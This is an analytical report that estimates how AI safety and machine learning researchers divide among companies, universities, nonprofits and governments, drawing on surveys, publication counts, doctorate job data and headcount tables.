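Most of the headcounts above rely on guesses about how many researchers each organisation employs. Survey respondents report where they work, and publication records list authors' employers. Neither source gives a total for the field, but both can be used to check how it divides among companies, universities and nonprofits.

### Surveys of people in the field

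AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that the company found nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and that it offered to donate $40 for each eligible reply. Respondents could name their employer. AE Studio published the 25 names they gave but not how many respondents worked at each, so the list doesn't show what share worked in each sector. It includes three frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) and a few university groups, and most of the rest are nonprofits or training programmes. Google DeepMind is missing, although McAleese had counted 20 researchers there in 2022. Either nobody from the company replied or those who did chose not to name their employer. AE Studio's survey of about 250 effective altruists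 excluded anyone doing technical alignment work.

*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that 70.9% of its 93 participants, all experts in AI safety or ethics, worked in academia. The organisers recruited them mainly at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but also through social media and by searching Google Scholar for people who had written high-impact papers. Academics are easier to reach in these ways, because conferences and papers are a large part of their job. Only 32 of the 93 gave technical research as their main area, so the academic share among technical researchers could be quite different.

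In 2024 MATS, which trains safety researchers, surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) responded. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Alumni on company safety teams generally chose the first category, so it mixes companies with nonprofits and universities. Independents made up more than a third of the alumni working on alignment, whereas in McAleese's 2025 table only two of 604 people have no organisation. Recent trainees are more likely than established researchers to be living on a grant between jobs, so the independent share of the whole field is probably much lower than a third, but it is unlikely to be as low as two in 604.

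MATS (2026) analysed a later survey with 123 respondents, but it is less useful for this purpose. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. In its table, all 18 respondents from one recent cohort are listed at a frontier lab and 94% of them at an AI safety organisation, so either the categories overlap or the table contains a mistake.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships. He found that around 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. When two readers were surprised that the 80% was so high, Clay replied that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". Some of the fellowships are governance programmes, one of which accounts for 118 of the profiles. Clay also estimated that about 30 of the 647 worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams, but he gave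 no figure for people on those teams.

| Who answered or appeared | Number | How the organisers found them | What it shows about employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 | forum posts | a list of names, no shares |
| Safety and ethics experts, 2026 | 93 | mainly one conference | 70.9% in academia |
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 72 | alumni list | 29% independent |
| Alumni of nine fellowships | 647 | LinkedIn | about 80% in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits |

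These results are compatible, because each covers the people its organisers could reach. The fellowships mostly lead to jobs at nonprofits and on safety teams, while a conference attracts academics. *AI Watch* and McAleese's tables are similarly biased towards organisations with good websites.

### Who doesn't reply

Most surveys can't show how the people who didn't reply differ from those who did. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is an exception, because its organisers recorded the sector of everyone they invited. They invited 303 experts on various AI risks, and 76 replied. People in industry made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% of those who replied, while the academic share rose from 37.6% to 40.8%.

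About 6 of the 52 people invited from industry replied (12%), compared with about 31 of the 114 academics (27%). If a field had equal numbers of company and university researchers and they replied at these rates, companies would appear to employ 30% of them instead of 50%. Six replies are too few for a precise correction, but company staff may well be less willing to answer questions about risks from their employer's products, in which case a survey of safety researchers would understate the companies' share.

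Email surveys generally have low response rates. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, invited 515 researchers and got 53 completed replies. It started from people who were first authors on important papers, so its sample isn't independent of the publication records. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a 10% response from 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Most of the safety researchers in that sample had been fellows of a single programme in Cambridge, so a breakdown of them by sector would mainly show where that programme's fellows went on to work.

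### Why a survey gives no total

Even a perfectly representative survey gives only shares of the field. If 40% of respondents work at universities, that means 240 university researchers in a field of 600 and 1,200 in a field of 3,000. The headcounts are the only source for the field's total size.

Matching two surveys would be one way around this. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. If one survey reached 125 researchers, another reached 120, and 25 people answered both, the estimate for the whole field would be

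125 × 120 ÷ 25 = 600

The method assumes that people who answer one survey are no more likely than others to answer the next. That is doubtful here, because keen readers of the same two forums would probably answer both. The overlap would then be too large and the estimate too low. With 40 people in both surveys instead of 25, the estimate would fall to 375. AE Studio released its raw data without names, so outsiders can't match its respondents to those in other surveys.

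Anyone surveying the field would also have to decide whom to count. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* gives the example of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which manages expenses for 26 research groups, pays living stipends to some researchers and supports work on risks other than AI. A researcher receiving one of its stipends could reasonably answer "nonprofit", "university" or "independent" when asked about their employer.

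### Estimates by research topic

Arb Research's review of technical safety instead estimated FTEs by research topic, which it calls an agenda. The figure of more than 500 for iterative alignment, the routine post-training discussed above, is one of these estimates. The review covers about 70 agendas, and adding up their FTEs would seem to give a total for the field.

Adding up the researchers under each agenda wouldn't give the total number of people, because people and work can appear under more than one agenda, according to the review's *Methodology* page. For example, Arb Research names Alex Cloud under three: removing dangerous knowledge from models, prompting mild misbehaviour in training to prevent worse, and studying how training on one narrow bad behaviour can make a model misbehave generally. The sum could count him three times. If the average researcher appeared under 1.5 agendas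 and counted in full under each, a sum of 900 would represent 600 people.

Adding ranges makes the problem worse. Suppose that one agenda has 10 to 50 FTEs, another has 20 to 60, and 10 people work on both. The simple sum is 30 to 110. Counting the shared people once gives 20 to 100, which is still too wide unless both estimates are wrong in the same direction. The iterative alignment estimate has no upper bound, so any sum that includes it has none either. Arb Research also left out misuse and security, so its agendas wouldn't cover everyone in McAleese's count even if they didn't overlap.

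The estimates are more useful for comparing topics. If the estimate of 500 people for iterative alignment is roughly right, that topic alone has nearly as many people as McAleese estimated for the whole field.

### How to credit a paper

Anyone can look up publication records, but papers often have authors from several employers, and the rule for dividing the credit affects the result. Whole counting credits a full paper to every sector with at least one author, while fractional counting divides the paper equally among its authors. If a paper has three authors from one university and one from a company, whole counting gives the university and the company one paper each, and fractional counting gives the university 0.75 and the company 0.25. Some counts instead credit the whole paper to the first author's employer.

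| Rule | University credit | Company credit | Company share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Fractional counting | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |
| First author only, from the university | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| First author only, from the company | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Whole counting favours a sector whose researchers often join other people's projects. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 study of three large machine learning conferences, found that Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had at least one author on 107. Fractional counting comes closer to measuring people's effort, but it divides credit equally among a paper's authors, so a supervisor who read two drafts gets as much as the student who spent a year on the experiments.

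### Safety's share of AI papers

The largest publication count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University. It uses a machine learning model to pick out safety articles from a large collection of English-language research. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the total at about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research.

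The newest data, on ETO's *AI safety* page, covers 2019 to 2024. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the world total, so the total must be about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety's share would then be nearly 3%, though it could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3% because both percentages are rounded.

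| Organisation | Safety articles, 2019–2024 (whole counting) |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 |
| Stanford University | 445 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 |
| Google | 363 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 |
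| Microsoft | 326 |

Only two of the top ten organizations are companies. The ten companies with the most safety articles have 1,787 between them, about 3% of the total, or slightly less if they wrote some of those articles together. Companies do better among the most cited tenth of articles, where Google comes third. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the ten companies, but Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, is eighth with 93 articles.

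Bosch's place on the list makes sense because ETO's definition is deliberately very broad. *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO's article about an earlier release, lists clusters of work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias, data poisoning and spotting unfamiliar inputs. Most of that work would be outside McAleese's count. ETO's figures are therefore evidence about who works on the safety and reliability of AI in general, but only weak evidence about who works on risks from advanced systems.

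The releases aren't comparable with each other either. In the previous one, American authors contributed to 30% of about 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. In the newest, they contributed to 11,829, even though the period is a year later and American output was growing. Google also fell from first place to seventh. ETO has improved its records of authors' employers, which probably explains much of the change.

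The conference study uses a definition closer to McAleese's, since it separates safety from fairness and general reliability. A language model classified 2,328 of 55,794 accepted papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 8.3% in the two conferences held so far in 2026. These conferences are selective and concentrate on machine learning, so their share should be higher than ETO's, which covers all kinds of AI research.

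The study also checked how many safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers it could check (16%) had one. The true share is somewhat higher, because the check relied on a list of known organisations and probably missed around 10% of affiliations. Still, most of these papers came from people whom a count of safety organisations would miss, which was Ben's criticism of McAleese's total. These people aren't necessarily full-time safety researchers, and the study doesn't measure how relevant each paper is to catastrophic risk.

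### Papers from the companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers from three frontier developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from January 2022 to July 2024. To be included, a paper had to be about making AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. It also had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who worked for one of the three. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability.

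The number is probably too low. Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024) is a LessWrong post sharing the study. In a comment on the post, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said the study had missed about half of his team's output. He listed three papers that clearly belonged, two more that belonged on a wide definition, and two blog posts. A co-author of the study replied that most of the missing papers had titles without the right keywords and weren't linked from the company's website. He didn't add them, because correcting only one company's list would have made the comparison inconsistent.

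The blog posts complicate comparisons between companies. The study included Anthropic's short interpretability updates because Anthropic's website listed them as papers. Google DeepMind had posts that Conmy considered just as good, but it didn't call them papers. A company can therefore seem to do more safety research by labeling more of its posts as papers.

Another commenter took the small total as strong evidence that most safety research happens outside the leading companies. Ryan Greenblatt replied that counting papers wasn't a good way to judge this, although he thought outside research was competitive with the companies' work and had probably contributed more to safety overall. Stein-Perlman called paper counts crude because they ignore quality and miss useful work in other forms.

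### Companies compared with universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. It found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

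Those are whole counts. Strauss and colleagues mostly used fractional counting, which also removes the credit of authors outside the eleven institutions. On that basis, 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies' were about safety. Multiplying these percentages by the fractional totals gives approximate numbers of safety papers.

| Measure | Six universities | Five companies | Companies' share |
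|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, whole counting | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety papers, fractional counting | about 430 | about 245 | 36% |
| All generative AI papers, fractional counting | 3,578 | 1,527 | 30% |
| Citations of all generative AI papers, fractional counting | 78,858 | 119,845 | 60% |

The choice of institutions affects the companies' share much more than the counting rule, which makes little difference here because the two groups wrote few papers together. If Strauss and colleagues had added Georgia Tech and Princeton, the companies' share would have fallen. ETO, which includes every university it can find, attributes about 3% of safety articles to its ten leading companies. Neither 3% nor 33% is a good estimate of the companies' share of safety researchers.

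The companies do far better when measured by citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. But a single paper can change a citation total a great deal. The data apparently omitted about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would have raised OpenAI's total for generative AI from 17,709 to nearly 31,000, with no change in the number of people who worked there.

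### From papers to people

Turning papers into researchers takes two further numbers, the average output per researcher and the share of the work that the count finds:

researchers = papers per year ÷ (papers per researcher per year × share found)

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers over 31 months, or about 31 a year. The table shows how many safety researchers the three companies would have under different assumptions.

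| Papers per researcher per year | Share of the work found | Implied researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 31 |
| 0.5 | all | 62 |
| 0.5 | half | 124 |
| 0.25 | half | 248 |

These assumptions are all believable. A large project can occupy ten people for a year and produce one paper, and engineers who build tools for others may never lead one. McAleese counted 55 researchers at these companies in 2022, while Benaich and Hogarth estimated 300 at large labs. The papers fit the first estimate easily and come close to fitting the second, so they can't show which is right.

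The share of safety researchers that publication records capture is especially uncertain for companies. Delaney and colleagues point out that a safety technique may also make a model more capable, which gives a company a reason to keep it from competitors. Publishing details of a safeguard can also help people get around it, and sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. Companies' reasons for not publishing may be getting stronger. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of published AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they mention reports that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. A company's published output could therefore fall even if its safety staff doubled.

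University researchers have more reason to publish than company researchers, since their careers depend on it, so paper counts alone don't show which sector has more people. Universities have about 64% of the safety papers in the fractional counts. If company and university researchers published equally often, universities would also have 64% of the people. That share would be 47% if company researchers published half as often as university researchers, and 37% if they published a third as often.

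Growth in papers is also a poor guide to growth in staff. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, more than 15 times as many, while McAleese's rounded total only doubled. Much of the increase must have come from researchers outside his list who took up safety topics. Some growth also comes from better searching. *Methodology* notes that Arb Research's review went from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025. Arb explained that it had "looked harder", and thought the field was growing by only around 20% a year.

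The 2026 conference papers allow a rough estimate of how many people the headcounts miss. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 604 researchers. If they wrote the 150 papers with a known connection to the field, they produced about one paper for every four people. At that rate, the other 804 papers would represent about 3,200 researchers, compared with 804 at one paper each. The higher figure is probably too high, because many people at safety organisations publish reports and blog posts instead of conference papers, and some of the 150 papers came from academics whose only connection was a grant. Many of the researchers on the other 804 papers also work on safety for only part of the year, so their number in FTEs would be lower.

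## Where machine learning research as a whole is done

Companies built 92% of the notable AI models released in 2025, but they produced only about 11% of the AI papers published in 2024. Both figures appear in the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Either figure could fairly be called industry's share of AI research, so a comparison with safety research depends heavily on which one is used.

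| Measure | What it counts | Latest company share |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | English-language papers worldwide, by sector | 11.5% (2024) |
| Papers at leading conferences | papers with at least one company author | 38% (2020), lower since |
| Most-cited papers | the 100 most-cited AI papers of the year | 6% (2024) |
| Notable models | models on a hand-picked list, by developer | 91.6% (2025) |
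| New AI doctorates | first jobs of graduates in the United States and Canada | 65% (2024) |
| Researchers employed | people, by employer | no direct figure |

The last row is the one that matches a count of safety researchers, and nobody seems to have published it for the whole field.

### Papers of every kind

The broadest measure comes from Stanford HAI, which used software to identify AI papers in OpenAlex, a free database of research publications. It found about 258,000 for 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. Among the 2024 papers whose authors' employers are known, academia produced 68.1%, government institutions 12.4%, industry 11.5% and nonprofits 4.6%, with the rest under "other". These percentages may exclude many papers, because Stanford HAI also can't assign a paper to a country when the employers are missing, and it had no country for 39% of the 2024 papers.

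The regional figures don't fit the worldwide company share of 11.5% very well. Companies produced about 25% of AI papers in the United States, 18% in China and 17% in Europe, and those three places account for roughly 59% of the papers with a known country. For the worldwide share to be as low as 11.5%, companies in all other countries, including India, Japan and South Korea, would have to produce less than 1% of those countries' papers. If they produced 10%, the worldwide share would be about 15%. The worldwide and regional charts probably follow different rules or cover different papers.

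The pattern is similar for preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of formal publication. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected about 127,000 AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found that academic institutions produced the most. They used a language model to classify each paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. In an early test on 100 records, the three models they tried classified 86 to 91% correctly, and they later added a second check using email addresses.

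Errors of that size distort small categories more than large ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers come from companies alone. If the model wrongly puts 5% of the other 950 in that category, it adds about 48 papers and almost doubles the category's apparent share.

### Papers at leading conferences

The standard account of industry's long rise in AI research is a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which MIT IDE discusses in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. They found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. They attributed the rise to companies being able to pay for computing power and skilled people that universities couldn't afford.

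The share has fallen since then. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then dropped noticeably. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) found a similar pattern for papers that companies and universities wrote together at two of those conferences. Their share was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and had declined by 2023.

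The number of company papers can rise even as their share falls. Coakley and colleagues write at one point that the number of industry papers has declined, but their chart shows percentages. The conferences grew very quickly in those years. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports about 2,445 accepted papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025 at a slightly different set of five conferences. For example, if companies had authors on 38% of 10,000 papers and later on 25% of 20,000, their papers would have increased from 3,800 to 5,000.

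Company secrecy may still explain part of the fall. Coakley and colleagues suggest that as AI became more profitable, companies grew reluctant to publish the work closest to their products. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) offers two other possible reasons for a drop in company-funded conference papers after 2020: preprints had become a quick alternative to conferences, and companies were cutting costs.

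Not every count shows a decline. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that the share of papers involving collaboration with industry rose in most of the five subfields it compared. The results may differ because the counts cover different publications and years. The conference results are better evidence about machine learning at the highest level, because two separate teams found the same turning point with different methods.

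The most recent conferences have published little about which sectors their papers come from. ICML (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, accepted 6,552 papers from 24,661 submissions. Google (2026) said its researchers were presenting over 130 of them, or about 2%, although the company has built more notable models since 2014 than any other organisation. A few famous laboratories therefore can't account for most of industry's conference papers. At the two conferences that Yamauchi and Katsurai studied, the companies with the most joint papers were Microsoft Research Asia (612) and Alibaba (544), both based in China.

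### How much depends on one co-author

The 38% figure comes from whole counting. Counting only papers written entirely by company staff as industry papers gives far lower numbers.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers about 58,700 papers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text and speech. Of these, 27.7% had at least one company author, but just 2.7% had only company authors. So nine in ten of the papers with a company author also had an academic author. At one of the field's main conferences, more than a third of papers had a company author.

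Fractional counting would put the company share between 2.7% and 27.7%. The share would be 11% if company staff made up a third of the authors on the joint papers, and 15% if they made up half.

The company share is lower still in a study by Färber and Tampakis, which *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises. The study covered about 72,000 purely academic AI papers, 3,800 joint papers and 1,500 papers from companies alone, so companies took part in 7% of the papers and wrote 2% by themselves. The counts cover different papers and years, but in all of them company researchers mostly publish with academics. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) found the same pattern in a sample of about 9,000 papers from four areas of AI, where purely academic papers were still the majority.

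This is compatible with Maganur and Kejriwal's finding that companies and universities collaborate much less than they would if authors mixed at random. Suppose that companies employ 20% of authors and every paper has five authors. With random mixing, 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of papers would have at least one company author, and almost none would have only company authors. If instead 25% of papers were joint and 3% were company-only, collaboration would be far below the random level, but most company papers would still be joint.

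The same calculation shows how larger teams can make industry look bigger. With three authors per paper instead of five, random mixing would put a company author on 49% of papers, although companies would still employ 20% of authors. Part of the rise from 22% to 38% could therefore reflect longer author lists. If company and university teams are about the same size, the share of papers with a company author is at least as high as companies' share of authorships, so 38% is best read as an upper limit on industry's share of the work published at conferences in 2020.

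### Highly cited papers and notable models

*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as those without. But in Stanford HAI's lists of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number from industry fell from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024, though the 2024 list could still change as citations build up.

Stanford HAI counts collaborations between companies and universities separately, so its 6 "industry" papers are apparently those that companies wrote without academics. They can't include every paper with a company author, because Google alone had authors on 7 of the 100, and Microsoft on 5. The drop from 19 to 6 may therefore partly reflect more joint work. The 6 also isn't comparable with the 38% for conferences, which includes joint papers.

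Models show the opposite trend. Stanford HAI uses a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. Epoch AI hand-picks models that advance the state of the art, have historical importance or attract many citations. Of the 95 it listed for 2025, companies built 87, companies and universities together built 5, and a university built 1. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba were responsible for 42 of the 95. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found a similar shift among the largest models, where industry's share rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

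Counting the models that Epoch AI lists helps show who builds advanced AI, but it's a very poor guide to where researchers work. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that in 2021 the average company model was 29 times as large as the average academic one, and size is a rough guide to computing cost. A university with 200 machine learning researchers may release no models that Epoch AI would list, while a company with 200 researchers and a very large computing budget might release five.

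### New doctorates

Data on where new PhDs take jobs comes closer to measuring where people work. The figures here come from the Taulbee Survey, an annual survey of computing departments in the United States and Canada. According to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004. In Stanford HAI's chapter on education, which continues the series, the industry share among those who took jobs in industry, academia or government was 49% in 2010, 70% in 2020 and 77% in 2022, then fell to 65% in 2024.

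Companies hired slightly more graduates in 2024 (288) than in 2022 (280), while the number going into academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI also gives the 2024 industry share as 62.75%, which is 288 out of all 459 graduates, including those who were self-employed, out of work or doing something else. Among only the 442 graduates in the three sectors, the share is 65%.

These numbers are small. Stanford HAI separately puts American doctorates in subjects relevant to AI software at about 6,000 in 2024, though that loose category includes applied mathematics. The survey doesn't cover Europe or China, or what graduates do once a company has hired them. A new machine learning PhD who goes to work on an advertising system counts the same as one who joins a research laboratory.

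Even a perfect record of first jobs would overstate companies' share of working researchers, because it leaves out current doctoral students, who do a lot of the research at universities. Suppose that every year looked like 2024, doctorates took five years and careers lasted another 20. The field would have 2,210 students, 5,760 people in industry and 3,080 elsewhere. Industry would then have 52% of the field, compared with 65% of first jobs. If only half of those in industry still did research, its share would be 35%. The calculation ignores people who change sectors, who could alter the result a good deal. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006.

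### Joint posts, funded students and unpublished work

Many researchers don't belong to just one sector. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) examined the affiliations on every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and noticed a growing number of authors with two, often a university post and a position at a major AI company. Their count can include both. A professor who spends one day a week at a company contributes 0.2 FTE to industry and 0.8 to academia, but counting the two affiliations equally would credit half to each. Under the rule behind the 38% figure, an otherwise academic paper with one such professor would be classified as an industry paper.

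Companies pay for some academic research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* estimates that large technology companies funded 10% of papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. A doctoral student on a company grant will usually list only a university, so most paper counts treat the work as academic. This is correct for a headcount by employer, since the student works at the university, but it hides how much of the research companies pay for. Internships can inflate industry's share, because a student who writes a paper during three months at a company may list the company as an affiliation.

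Every figure based on papers understates how much research industry does, because most of the work that goes into a commercial model is never published. Developers also disclose less about the models themselves than they used to. They released no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

The table shows how each problem changes the apparent company share, compared with the true share of researchers by employer.

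| Measure | Joint posts | Doctoral students with company funding | Unpublished company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | slightly too high | about right, unless interns list the company | too low |
| Papers at leading conferences | too high | too high if interns list the company | too low |
| Most-cited papers | too low, because joint papers are separate | little effect | too low |
| Notable models | little effect | little effect | slightly too low, since some models stay secret |
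| New AI doctorates | little effect | too high, because it omits all current students | no effect |

Counts of conference papers can overstate or understate industry's share of research, and there is no good reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Which error is larger may also have changed as companies have become more secretive. In 2020, counting every paper with a company co-author probably exaggerated industry's share of published research. By 2026, the larger error could be leaving out company work that never reaches a conference.

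Notable models also give much too high a share because they depend far more on computing budgets than on the number of researchers. The table doesn't cover this reason.

### How many machine learning researchers there are

Estimates of the total run from tens of thousands to more than half a million, mainly because they count different groups.

| Basis | Number | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS reviewers, 2025 | 21,921 | technical reviewers for one conference |
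| Leech's estimate, 2020 | 84,000 to 103,000 | academic computer scientists working on AI |
| Attendance at major AI conferences, 2025 | about 101,000 | attendances, including online ones |
| Authors studied by Ahmed and colleagues | 220,232 | everyone on 115,234 papers |
| Zeki's database, 2025 | about 523,000 | authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China |

The number of NeurIPS reviewers is a sensible minimum for a headcount of machine learning researchers. NeurIPS (2025) had almost 22,000 reviewers for 21,575 submissions. Reviewers must know the field well enough to judge a technical paper, and many machine learning researchers didn't review for NeurIPS that year. But not all reviewers work full time on machine learning, so their number isn't a minimum for full-time equivalents.

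Attendance figures are harder to interpret. Someone who goes to both NeurIPS and ICML counts twice, and attendees include recruiters and people who only want to learn. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* reports the author total from Ahmed and colleagues, which includes anyone who ever appeared on one of the papers. Many of them will have left research since.

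The largest estimate comes from Zeki, a company that identifies people from their research, datasets and models. Stanford HAI uses Zeki's data to count 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The 21 countries in the chart total about 523,000. Including China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country, would raise this considerably. However, Zeki counts developers as well as researchers, and only 42% of the people it found in the United States, about 93,000, have a doctorate.

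A rough calculation from paper counts shows how the range arises. If each NeurIPS submission had five authors and the average author appeared on two submissions, about 54,000 people tried to publish there in 2025. Under the same assumptions, the 258,000 AI papers of 2024 came from 645,000 people. This second group includes people who apply a standard method to crop yields or hospital scans, many of whom would not call themselves machine learning researchers. If people in the group spent an average of a fifth of their time on AI research, their work would equal 129,000 FTEs.

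Around 100,000 FTEs is a reasonable guess for the total, but half or twice that would also fit the evidence. The figure is lower if it counts only people who develop new machine learning methods, and higher if it includes everyone who uses such methods in research.

### The nearest thing to a headcount

A direct answer would need a list of researchers, with each person's main employer and the share of their time spent on research. Zeki's database comes closest because it lists people instead of papers, but Stanford HAI breaks it down by country, education and gender, not by sector.

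Of the measures with a sector breakdown, the share of all AI papers is the closest to a headcount. It covers every kind of employer in most of the world, and it doesn't depend on who can afford to train a large model. Its main fault is that it misses unpublished work. If company researchers publish half as often as everyone else, companies' 11.5% of papers would correspond to 21% of researchers. If they publish a third as often, it would be 28%, and if a tenth as often, 56%. Nobody has measured the ratio, and it probably differs a lot between a company like Microsoft, whose researchers publish heavily, and one that keeps almost everything private.

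The doctorate figures suggest a somewhat higher share, from about 35 to 52% in the illustration above. These figures come from North America, where companies also produce a larger share of papers than elsewhere. Together, the two approaches suggest that companies employ between a fifth and a half of machine learning researchers. Universities probably employ most of the rest. Government institutions produce 12% of papers worldwide and 25% in China, where the category probably includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

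Nonprofits hardly appear in these data. They produced 4.6% of AI papers worldwide in 2024 and 2.2% of those in China. The Taulbee figures have no separate category for them. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 2 are in the category that would include a nonprofit working alone. Some studies don't count nonprofits separately. Yamauchi and Katsurai, for example, started with eight types of institution, then treated companies as industry and everything else as academia, including nonprofits, hospitals and government bodies. Coakley and colleagues also used only two groups, because their set of 400 hand-checked papers had 11 written entirely by company authors, too few to test a third group. Independent researchers are even harder to find. A paper by someone who lives on a grant and lists no institution may be classed as "unknown", and Stanford HAI leaves such papers out of its sector shares.

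## How the sector shares compare

Nonprofits employ 254 of the 604 technical FTEs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, or 42%, more than any other sector. Companies of all kinds employ 27%, universities 23% and governments 8%. McAleese grouped his organisations by research topic, not by type of employer, so these shares come from classifying each of his 66 active rows. The table also includes a classification of the rows in his earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*.

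| Sector | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Largest groups in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 55 (20%) | 90 (15%) | Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 |
| Other companies | 26 (9%) | 73 (12%) | Goodfire 29, Conjecture 10 |
| Universities | 68 (25%) | 136 (23%) | Stanford Center for AI Safety 20, David Krueger's group 15 |
| Nonprofits and independents | 48 (17%) | 254 (42%) | METR 31, Apart Research 30, MATS 20 |
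| Government | 0 | 51 (8%) | UK AI Security Institute 50 |
| "Other", unsorted | 80 (29%) | no row | |
| Total | 277 | 604 | |

Six FTEs make up one percentage point in 2025, so most of the doubtful cases barely change the shares. For example, the university row includes a research group in Prague and a student team at Harvard, with 5 FTEs each. Moving both to the nonprofits would lower the university share from 23% to 21%. The Stanford Center for AI Safety has the most FTEs of any university group, but Leech used it as his example of adjacent work. Leaving it out alone would lower the share to 20%. Using Ben's figure of 18 FTEs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI instead of McAleese's 10 would raise the share from 23% to 24%.

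The government share depends almost entirely on one British institute. McAleese listed the European AI Office (50 FTEs) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10 FTEs) in his non-technical table, though both have some technical staff. If all 60 FTEs did technical research, which is unlikely, the government share would double to 17%.

### Changes since 2022

The two tables can't show whether the nonprofit share rose or fell over the three years from 2022. The listed share rose from 17% to 42%, but the 2022 table put 80 people in an "other" row that mixed independent researchers with trainees and students. If all 80 belonged with the nonprofits and independents, that sector already had 46% in 2022. If they were all university students, universities had 53% that year.

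The frontier developers' apparent decline from 20% to 15% is just as uncertain. McAleese's 2022 ranges for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic add up to between 15 and 150 researchers, or 6% to 40% of the field if every other row is unchanged. The 2025 share also depends on McAleese's figure for OpenAI, which is almost certainly too low.

The founding dates in the 2025 table are more informative. The table dates the Prague group to 2023, but McAleese had already counted it in 2022. Without it, groups that started in 2023 or later have 238 FTEs between them:

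- nonprofits: 126
- companies other than the frontier developers: 53
- governments: 51
- Meta's new team: 5
- universities: 3, all in one group at George Washington University

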